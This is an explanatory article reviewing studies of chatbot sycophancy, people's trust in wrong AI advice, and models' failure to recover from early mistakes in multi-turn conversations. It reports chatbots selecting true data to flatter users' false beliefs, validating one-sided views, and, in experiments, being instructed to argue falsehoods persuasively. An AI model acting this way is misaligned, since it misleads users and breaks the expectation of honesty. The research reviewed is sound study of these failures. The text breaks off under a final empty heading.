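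A chatbot that reports only true data can still mislead a user by choosing which data to report. Suppose the user voices a false answer, and in each round the chatbot has two pieces of data, each with a 2/5 chance of supporting that answer. A chatbot that picks at random will support the user 40% of the time, and over many rounds its messages will lead the user back to the truth. A chatbot that looks for support will find some unless both pieces point the other way, so it can support the user 64% of the time, and its reports together will favor the false answer even though each one is accurate. With five pieces to choose from, it can support the user 92% of the time.

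Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its reports would give them much less weight. With five pieces of evidence to choose from, a fully sycophantic chatbot would find support for the user's view 99% of the time if the view were true and 92% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.07, but a naive user treats it as 1.5. The more material a chatbot has to choose from, the less its agreement means, and a chatbot that can search the web has a great deal.

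If a chatbot tends to agree with the user, its failure to find support for the user's view would be much more informative than its finding support. If it still reports something against that view, the user should take the report seriously.

For naive users, though, made-up data remains the larger danger. They had fewer spirals with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true data than with a non-sycophantic one that made up data at random. So checking a chatbot's facts is worthwhile, but even if every fact is correct, the selection may still be biased.

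### Why a warning helps but does not fully protect

The warned user in the simulation is much more sophisticated than someone who has read a notice saying that chatbots can be wrong. They know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but do not know the sycophancy rate. They start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and update their beliefs about the question and the chatbot at the same time.

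At high sycophancy rates, this works well. The chatbot supports whatever the user says, including opposite opinions in different rounds, so the user notices the pattern and stops relying on the chatbot. Their belief stays near 50%, so they avoid the false belief but learn very little about the question.

Moderate rates of flattery are more dangerous because the chatbot is sometimes informative. If a user has voiced the same opinion for several rounds and the chatbot has mostly agreed, either the chatbot is flattering them or they are right. Both would produce the same messages. Some users attribute too much of the agreement to being right, and a few of them become certain of a false answer.

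Sycophancy is harder to notice when a chatbot selects from true data than when it invents data. A chatbot limited to true data sometimes has to disagree, which makes it look more independent than it is, while one that invents data can arouse suspicion by agreeing every time. Chandra and colleagues found that warned users were more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that could invent data.

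A general result in probability theory limits how often a user whose assumptions are correct can be badly misled. If every sycophancy rate is equally likely and the user starts at 50%, the chance that they ever become 99% confident in the false answer is at most about 1% averaged over all the rates, though it can be higher at particular rates. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases in risk as small, but note that even a small increase could affect many people when a billion use chatbots. Real users are unlikely to have such an accurate picture of the chatbot, so a warning would probably protect them less.

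Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation and added a second stage, in which the user talks to another person who knows nothing about the chatbot. At a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded and almost no warned users did. Yet warned users affected the next person's beliefs 85 to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg argues that a warned user sounds moderate and reasonable, so the listener has no reason to suspect the bias that remains.

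Konigsberg's measure of this effect allows a less worrying explanation. It is the average gap between the listener's final belief and what that belief would have been if the first user had talked to an impartial chatbot. Someone who talks to an impartial chatbot for long enough will usually learn the truth and pass it on. A warned user who has sensibly remained undecided has no truth to pass on, and the resulting gap also registers as contagion. The result may therefore largely reflect listeners missing a chance to learn the truth, rather than careful users spreading false beliefs.

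### What the simulation leaves out

According to The Decoder, the biggest caveat is that the simulation is far from real conditions. It reduces complicated beliefs to a question with two answers and replaces the user with an ideal reasoner, so it cannot show how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues present the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. They argue that if even a perfectly rational user is vulnerable, real users should be too.

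That argument is persuasive for someone who only reads the chatbot's replies and updates their beliefs. But unlike the simulated user, real people can ask a colleague, lose interest or refuse to take a chatbot's word for anything. They may also react less strongly to each message. A user who gave every message half the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes would need 23 net confirming messages to pass 99%, rather than 12. So an ordinary person could sometimes do better than the simulation's ideal reasoner.

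The restriction to two answers leaves out another common mistake, omitting the true explanation from the list. Suppose the library volunteer considers only two possibilities, that visits reliably recover after a slump or that a library is equally likely to go up or down. Each library that rebounds doubles the odds in favour of the first. After 60 libraries, the odds are about a quintillion to one. The true explanation, that the definition guarantees a rebound, also predicts 60 out of 60, so the data can't favour the first possibility over it. The volunteer would get this result even if the chatbot did the sums without offering an opinion. Suggesting the missing explanation would have helped more than any amount of impartial data about the other two.

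In the simulation, the chatbot also collects new data in every round, so each message counts as separate evidence. In a real inquiry, a chatbot may reword one reason twelve times or draw twelve conclusions from one spreadsheet. The volunteer's summary, formula and draft paper all depended on the same definition, so anyone who counted them as separate confirmations would become too confident, even if the chatbot had not been selective.

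Nothing from outside the conversation reaches the simulated user either. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) included outside information in a different kind of model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. In their model, the user's belief tends to return to a stable level, and sycophancy pushes against this. The strength of the push is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, so there is no push if either is zero.

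In this model, when the user starts with no preference between the two answers, a weak push has no lasting effect and the belief returns to 50%. Above a threshold, the belief settles on one side or the other, reaching about 90% when the push is twice the threshold. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, even a low sycophancy rate makes spirals more common, and beliefs never fade without new evidence. Which model is more realistic depends on whether people's confidence falls when nobody reinforces it, and neither paper tests that on people.

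In the model that Ghosh and colleagues built, strong and genuine outside evidence can reverse a false belief, but evidence chosen by the chatbot to suit the user pushes the user further toward it. A simpler calculation with Bayes' rule also shows that outside evidence can reverse a belief. Twelve net confirming messages make the odds about 130 to 1 in the belief's favor. If the user then sees an independent result that is 1,000 times as likely when the belief is false, their confidence falls from 99.2% to about 11%. One good test can outweigh a long run of agreement if the user looks at the result and believes it.

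Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a way to detect sycophancy. The user starts several separate conversations while uncertain, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in the rest. If the chatbot offers conflicting evidence that matches the user's leaning each time, it may be sycophantic. This addresses the warned user's main difficulty, which is that someone who always voices the same opinion can't easily tell flattery from being right. This test would not expose a mistake the chatbot makes whichever way the user leans. The library volunteer could have told one chatbot that rebounds seemed likely and another that they seemed unlikely, and both might have calculated 60 out of 60 from the same faulty definition.

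The simulated chatbot is also simpler than a real one. It responds only to the user's latest opinion and doesn't remember its own earlier messages, so a user who changes their mind immediately gets support for the new opinion. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbots' strongest influence was on their own later messages. Chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate. These findings suggest that a real chatbot may keep supporting an idea after the user has begun to doubt it.

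Finally, every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds, and the user cannot leave early. With the likelihoods used above, a user needs at least twelve rounds to become 99% confident. Half of the conversations in the 19 users' chat logs were shorter than that. Seven confirming replies would take a naive user from 50% to about 94%, which is far too confident but not a catastrophic spiral by this definition. A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions could continue from there the next day.

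If users tend to stop when the chatbot disagrees with them and continue when it encourages them, the longest conversations will mostly involve users it has agreed with. The users who most need to stop would then be the least likely to do so, which means that being able to leave would not protect everyone equally. Long conversations would also look more dangerous than they are, because some of the people in them would have been convinced anyway.

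A sycophantic chatbot can also give people useful information while agreeing with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, yet on average moved their choices away from those leanings.

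## What experiments show about people's trust in AI answers

Real people might resist a misleading chatbot better than the simulated users did, if they notice its repeated errors and stop listening to it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). People learned to rely less on a bad assistant only when the researchers told them the right answers.

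### An assistant that is always wrong

Each person first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence from 0% (entirely unsure) to 100%. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The person then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first experiment the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. They warned people that the advisor might not always be correct.

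In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every person, and the researchers counted how many switched to its answer.

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched if the assistant had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right in two and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, 128 other students did the same thing without learning the right answers, and the three rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's earlier mistakes made almost no difference.

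These rates are high partly because the fifth question was one the person had been very unsure about. In the first experiment, about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the fifth question was now the one the person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some people got a one-line hint that stated the supposedly correct answer without reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

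| Assistant's record in the first four rounds | Conversation, right answers revealed | Conversation, not revealed | Hint, right answers revealed | Hint, not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

When people did not learn the right answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time talked 48% of them out of something they knew. This was not statistically different from the comparison figure of 38%, so the assistant's record seems to have had no effect. Learning the right answers cut the 48% to 21%. Conversations also changed far more minds than hints did.

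Feedback can also mislead people. When people could see that the assistant had been right four times, 67% followed its wrong answer on the fifth question. Checking an assistant's past answers helps only if they are a good guide to the next one. The library volunteer could have checked the model's sums, found them all correct and become more willing to accept the faulty definition.

People sometimes noticed that the assistant was unreliable and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, they gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice. In the second, they rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but switched to its answer just as often. The person who recognised a delusional spiral and asked the chatbot to help analyse it may also have been relying on an assistant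 they had noticed was unreliable.

The conversations also made people more confident without making their answers more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. The assistant was right on that question only half the time, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to improve.

People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder for an AI to persuade on those subjects. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but only by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale measuring that trait. Being sure of a correct answer helped more. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had a 17-point advantage over one arguing for a falsehood when the person was 90% confident,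 but only a one-point advantage at 50%, which is often much closer to the confidence of someone exploring a new theory.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The 263 people who made the decisions were recruited online and learned the right answers as they went along. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the AI may simply have argued better. The human advisors had to defend randomly assigned positions, often on subjects they knew little about, and their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI.

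People trusted the AI advisor more than the human one from the first conversation, before either had a track record. When the advisor disagreed with them, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% switched to the human's. Trust in the AI started high, and evidence of mistakes lowered it.

Participants in these experiments earned nothing for being right, which may have made them quicker to give in. The assistants' errors were also deliberate, and a model might argue differently when its errors are unintended.

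### Chatbots that take the user's side

In the library example, the model never tried to talk the volunteer out of anything. The experiments by Jones and colleagues reveal little about that situation, because when their assistant agreed with someone, the person was usually about 90% confident already, and that confidence could not rise much further.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that studied agreement more directly. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and question another's, and gave it no instructions for a third group. A fourth group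 talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

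The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested what caused this. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts about the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts were the main cause of the more extreme and certain attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the simulations in which a chatbot misled people by selecting true data. It also suggests that telling a chatbot to stop paying compliments could make it less pleasant without making it much less misleading.

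Jones and colleagues found partly contrary evidence on flattery. When an assistant flattered the person in its first message, the odds that it would win the argument were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. GPT-5 was still very persuasive although it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

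Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A user who wants a fair opinion could reject the chatbot that offers useful objections and keep the one that repeats their own view. However, becoming more certain of a political attitude, unlike a factual belief, is not necessarily a mistake. The study was still a preprint in January 2026.

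Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on disputes between people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how those who got the sycophantic version differed from the rest.

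| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | about 62% higher | about 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | about 43% higher | about 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | about 25% higher | about 10% lower |

Neither the reply's style nor a label saying it came from an AI made a significant difference to either outcome.

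The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use. Each experiment compared sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, but none included a group that received no reply. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people think less of their own conduct, and not only from flattery making them more sure of themselves.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted those models more and were more willing to use them again. A developer who relied on such ratings would reward the version that left people less willing to reconsider. A user's feeling that a chatbot has given excellent advice is weak evidence that the advice is excellent.

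### Detailed answers in a measured tone

How an answer is written also affects how much people shift their views towards it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions, on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response to each. The researchers varied how many facts, statistics and citations the response contained, and whether it sounded unsure, moderately confident or certain.

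Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings, but they were less likely to make someone change sides. People sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it, and this happened more often when the AI sounded unsure.

A measured tone can therefore make an answer more persuasive without making it more accurate. The model's summary in the library example had much the same form, with plenty of figures and a rebound "perhaps" due to loyal visitors. That "perhaps" applied only to the cause, so a reader could take it as a sign of caution and still accept without question that the rebound existed.

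Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which AI explanations that presented false claims as true, or true claims as false, persuaded people more than accurate explanations did.

### Why the work feels productive

Before chatbots, a finished piece of writing gave a fair idea of what its author understood. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* gives the example of a novice's essay, which can now look like an expert's because the AI system supplies some of the competence. The volunteer's draft paper, with its abstract and charts, might impress a colleague and also the volunteer, who has watched it take shape and understood each sentence.

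People can mistake easy reading for understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites 2005 experiments by Koriat and Bjork in which students were strongly overconfident about material that felt fluent. Those experiments predate chatbots, so they support the general idea but don't show how large the effect is in a long AI conversation.

The law school test that Fernandes and colleagues used gives a more direct measure. Before they started, people working with ChatGPT expected to get 16.0 of the 20 problems right on average. They got 13.0 right but afterwards thought they had got 16.5, so their estimate was slightly further from the truth after working through the problems than before.

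Much of this may have been overconfidence in the AI. Afterwards, people guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65, slightly more than they managed with its help. They also seem to have overrated themselves, guessing that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, while a large comparison group who had taken the test without it averaged 9.5.

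People's confidence was not much help in finding the mistakes either. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 when their answer was right and 77 when it was wrong. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and many copied in the problem and accepted the solution.

Fernandes and colleagues repeated the study with 452 people, including their own comparison group that didn't use AI, and offered money for accurate self-assessment. They found the same pattern. In the first study, people with more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at judging their own performance (a correlation of 0.21).

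AI does not always make people overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they guessed too low. The group that had used AI without extra feedback or rewards guessed 0.53 questions too low on average, compared with 0.93 in the group without AI, but the differences among the study's five groups were not significant. The direction of the error may depend on the task, so the law school result may not apply to every use of a chatbot.

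People can also misjudge how much time and effort AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people had predicted. There were no significant time savings, and those who worked without AI reported less mental effort. This may not apply to bigger jobs. A chatbot can certainly draft a paper faster than the volunteer could, but the volunteer still reaches the wrong conclusion.

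*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a shift among AI users from creating work to fitting together what the AI has produced, which makes them more likely to accept something because it looks plausible. In the library example, the volunteer chose the definition but left the calculations, summary and explanation to the model. Doing a few of the calculations by hand might have revealed the flaw in the definition.

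### When a conversation corrects a false belief

A persuasive chatbot can also lead people towards the truth. Wu and colleagues describe work by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories by countering their particular reasons for believing them. They also cite a study in which AI helped ordinary online workers check facts almost as accurately as journalists.

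The experiments on unreliable assistants also found some benefits. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisors, people's accuracy on the first four questions rose from 50% to 69%, because the advisors were right about three quarters of the time. In the third experiment, when people did not learn the right answers, a conversation in the first four rounds was more likely to change their minds if the AI argued for the truth (81%) than if it argued for a falsehood (48%). Without a conversation, true hints had no such advantage over false ones. Discussion seems to have helped people detect some false arguments, at least on questions where they had started out confident.

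Chatbots may improve people's beliefs overall. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports the *Financial Times* data editor's argument that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If most people ask about things experts already understand, this effect could outweigh the harm from a smaller number of false theories.

But in studies of AI persuasion, such as the conspiracy dialogues, researchers typically instruct the model to change the person's mind. The volunteer in the library inquiry asked the model to develop an idea, and took the idea for granted in each new request. Asking for objections can make a conversation more like these experiments, but when the volunteer did so in exchange 7, the model missed the one objection that mattered.

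The model's knowledge also matters. A model can draw on the many existing rebuttals of well-known conspiracy theories, but none exists for a theory that a user invented last week. Jones and colleagues raise a related problem with their own results. When their AI argued for the truth, it was also arguing for the answer it would have given if asked neutrally, so its advantage might disappear on questions where the model is mistaken.

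### Minutes in the laboratory and weeks in real life

Most of these studies are far shorter than the inquiries that go wrong. Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle with three rounds. Fernandes and colleagues' first study took 42 minutes. Allan Brooks, by contrast, talked to ChatGPT for about three weeks.

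*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed people for three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When people could choose how the AI responded, most preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

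These results suggest one way that three weeks of agreement from a chatbot could make someone more certain of a false theory. A person who takes more questions to the chatbot and fewer to friends has fewer chances to hear that an idea is wrong. But the results concern relationships, so they do not show whether the agreement actually makes people more certain.

Other research on repeated use is also indirect. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which repeated feedback between people and AI could amplify biases. *Characterizing the spiral* notes that in the chat logs Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion or ascribed grand significance to the user. That is a correlation, and people already absorbed in an idea may have both talked longer and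 drawn more endorsements.

More time could make a mistaken user either more or less confident. Over three weeks, a forecast can fail or a colleague can point out the flaw. Jones and colleagues found that a few clear corrections reduced people's reliance on a bad assistant. When people in their second experiment received no corrections, their reliance did not change over the five conversations. But those people had spent only a few minutes on each answer, while someone who has spent weeks on a theory has much more to lose by giving it up.

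## Why a model often fails to recover from an early mistake in a conversation

A language model often sticks to an early answer because its earlier replies are part of the text from which it writes the next one. It does this even though it loses nothing by changing its answer, unlike a person who may not want to give up a theory after spending weeks on it. Several groups of researchers have measured how much this reduces accuracy, but they disagree about the cause.

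### How a guess becomes part of the conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary instructions into pieces and gave them to models one message at a time. In one example, a school arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

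Suppose the melting comes up late:

1. The user asks how long Jay needs, and says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60.
2. The model answers three hours. This fits what the user has said so far, but it assumes that nothing else matters.
3. The chatbot's software adds the answer to the context.
4. The user mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes.
5. The model writes its next reply from a text that now contains all the facts and a worked answer of three hours.

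The model can go back to the facts and get the correct answer, five hours. It can also build on the earlier answer of three hours. In that time 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That answer uses the new fact and looks careful, but it is wrong because snowballs keep melting while Jay makes the replacements.

### What happens when instructions arrive in pieces

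Laban and colleagues did this with 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The team tested 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

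Scores were 39% lower on average when the model got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it got the original instruction all at once. A model that scored 90 would fall to about 55. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main problem. The 39% figure understates the drop, because the researchers counted the best answer a model gave at any point in the conversation, while a model with the full instruction had only one attempt.

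Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, so they could measure ability and reliability separately. They took a score near the top of the ten (the 90th percentile) as the model's ability, and the gap between that and a score near the bottom (the 10th percentile) as its unreliability. Splitting the instructions lowered ability by about 16% but more than doubled the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 in good runs and from 70 to 20 in bad ones. The model could still solve most of the problems, but its success depended much more on how the conversation happened to go. Even with the deliberate randomness in the models' replies turned off, a gap of about 30 points remained.

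Attempting a full answer early seems to hurt a model's performance. In the coding and arithmetic conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers did not control when a model answered, so part of this difference may come from the problems themselves. But even the programs that worked were 27% longer than those the models wrote from a full instruction, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

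In one extra task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation into English, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they had the whole document. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation valid, whereas one new fact in the snowball problem changes the whole answer. The library inquiry is like the snowball problem because correcting the definition would have changed everything after it.

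### Newer models on the same and similar tests

Models have improved only a little on this test since then. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The biggest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss for GPT-5.2 on four of the six tasks. Its average fell from 91.1 to 48.5. (The paper gives the first figure as 92.7, which does not match its task scores.) A version of DeepSeek V3.2 that reasons before answering fell from 94.7 to 60.8. With split instructions, the setting closest to a real conversation, the much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6, higher than GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors, which may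 do better.

Results on related tests vary widely between models. In *SCB* (2026), a test of models that converse by voice, splitting the instructions lowered GPT-4o Realtime's score by 5 percentage points and its smaller version's by 25. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied Laban and colleagues' design to systems that look up documents before they answer. For some of these systems, the rewording caused much of the loss even without any conversation.

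*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second. The follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder, so the conversation history may not have caused the drop. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested whether assistants could still use evidence from a user's past as the state of the conversation changed, provides a clear counterexample to this decline. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three states, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a quarter of its correct answers.

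### Taking away the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help even when the user's messages stay the same. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* by replacing each earlier reply in the split arithmetic problems with a placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that succeeded only after this change, the model had originally invented a detail and kept using it. In another, it had carried faulty reasoning through several rounds and so concluded that the problem was impossible.

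The team then tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations, with GPT-5 judging the replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality a little, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. More than a third of the users' messages made sense without any history.

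Huang and colleagues also had a model look for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. It found them in about 14% of 729 replies, and 39% of the 150 conversations had at least one. The most common kind was sticking to an earlier assumption or task after the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

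To check whether the amount of text caused the errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The errors disappeared from all 96 replies they tested. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies matters more than their length, but the evidence is limited because a model can't repeat a false fact that has been removed, and some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

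Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, reached a similar conclusion from failed conversations. They tested small open models on problems the models usually solved when given all the information at once. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they traced 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies and the rest to new errors in the last one. The final reply resembled the previous one about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones. The models seem to have continued from their previous reply whether or not it was good.

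Removing history can also do harm. In March 2026, a bug in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code kept deleting the model's older reasoning from some sessions. Anthropic said this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Misreading what the user meant

Liu and colleagues put the blame on a misunderstanding. Users often don't comment on a wrong guess and simply add their next requirement, which a model may take as approval. The model then solves the wrong problem competently. They express this as

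P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, R is the reply, and the sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. The first factor is the chance that the model writes R if it reads the user's intention as I, and the second is the chance that it reads the intention that way. Suppose GPT-5.2 solves 91% of the problems it understands and none that it misunderstands. Its score of 48.5 would mean that it understands the user about 53% of the time, since 0.91 × 0.53 ≈ 0.48.

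If this explanation is right, restating the request clearly should help a lot, and better memory should help very little, because the facts are already in the conversation. Results from Liu and colleagues fit both predictions. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which they gave to the model under test. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 60.8 to 81.9. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.6 to 73.9 with rewriting, but only to 56.5 with a tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation.

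But the rewriting also hid the earlier replies from the model that answered, so Huang and colleagues' explanation predicts the same improvement. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to restate the complete request while leaving the old conversation above it. Laban and colleagues had already tested this in one setting, where the user ended the conversation with a list of everything said so far. In their later conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that this last message also told the model its earlier answers were wrong. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

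| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a correction and the full list | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The restatement raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, as we would expect from Liu and colleagues' explanation. But the model scored 14.3 points higher still when it received the same list in a new conversation, without the old replies. So both explanations seem partly right.

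These figures also show how much a bad start can hurt a model's performance. About 41% of GPT-4o's conversations had failed before the last message, and the correction and full list rescued roughly 43% of those. Since GPT-4o solved 90.9% of the problems when given only a list, it would have solved at least 78% of the ones it had failed if given the list in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

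Training has considerably improved models' scores when instructions are split across messages. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to hold back until it had enough information and to match the answers it gave when it had the whole instruction. Its score with split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Chen and colleagues' training raised another small model's score on split arithmetic problems from 77% to 90%. Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap by themselves, because the user's messages leave out information that the model needs. That may be true early in a conversation, but by the end of these tests the user has supplied everything.

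### Finding the message that went wrong

Starting again removes the mistake but can also remove useful work. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tried to find the messages the model had misread and repair only those. If a few misreadings spoil an otherwise sound conversation, this should be quicker than starting again.

Their system, Loci, treats each exchange as ruling out some of the things the user might want. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m. The assistant has now ruled out the right flight, so every suggestion it makes will be wrong. When the user rejects one, Loci gives each of the assistant's earlier readings a score, which is the total probability of the options it ruled out:

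score of a reading = Σ (probability of each option that the reading ruled out)

For example, suppose four other flights are equally likely to be the right one. If the assistant's reading of the departure time ruled out three of them and its reading of the price ruled out the fourth, the time reading scores 75% and the price reading 25%. Loci would treat the time reading as the more likely mistake. Depending on a reading's score, Loci drops it, asks the user to confirm it, or leaves it alone.

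Morosini and colleagues first planted errors in a game of twenty questions. At the highest error rate, the reading that Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method. They then let Llama 3.1 8B make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, reaching the right answer took 8 further exchanges on average with Loci, compared with 42 when starting again. Loci also worked better than asking the model to find its own mistakes.

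Restarting did badly partly because the new game kept only the fact that the last guess was wrong. This made it a much harsher test than what Laban and colleagues suggest, which is taking a list of requirements to a new conversation. In booking dialogues, where the assistant could easily ask for the lost details again, restarting took 3.2 exchanges and Loci took 2.6.

Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want, and it needs the user to reject wrong answers. A person developing a new theory can't provide either. Nobody could have listed all the possible explanations of the library data in advance, and the volunteer was pleased with the answers.

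### When errors lead to more errors

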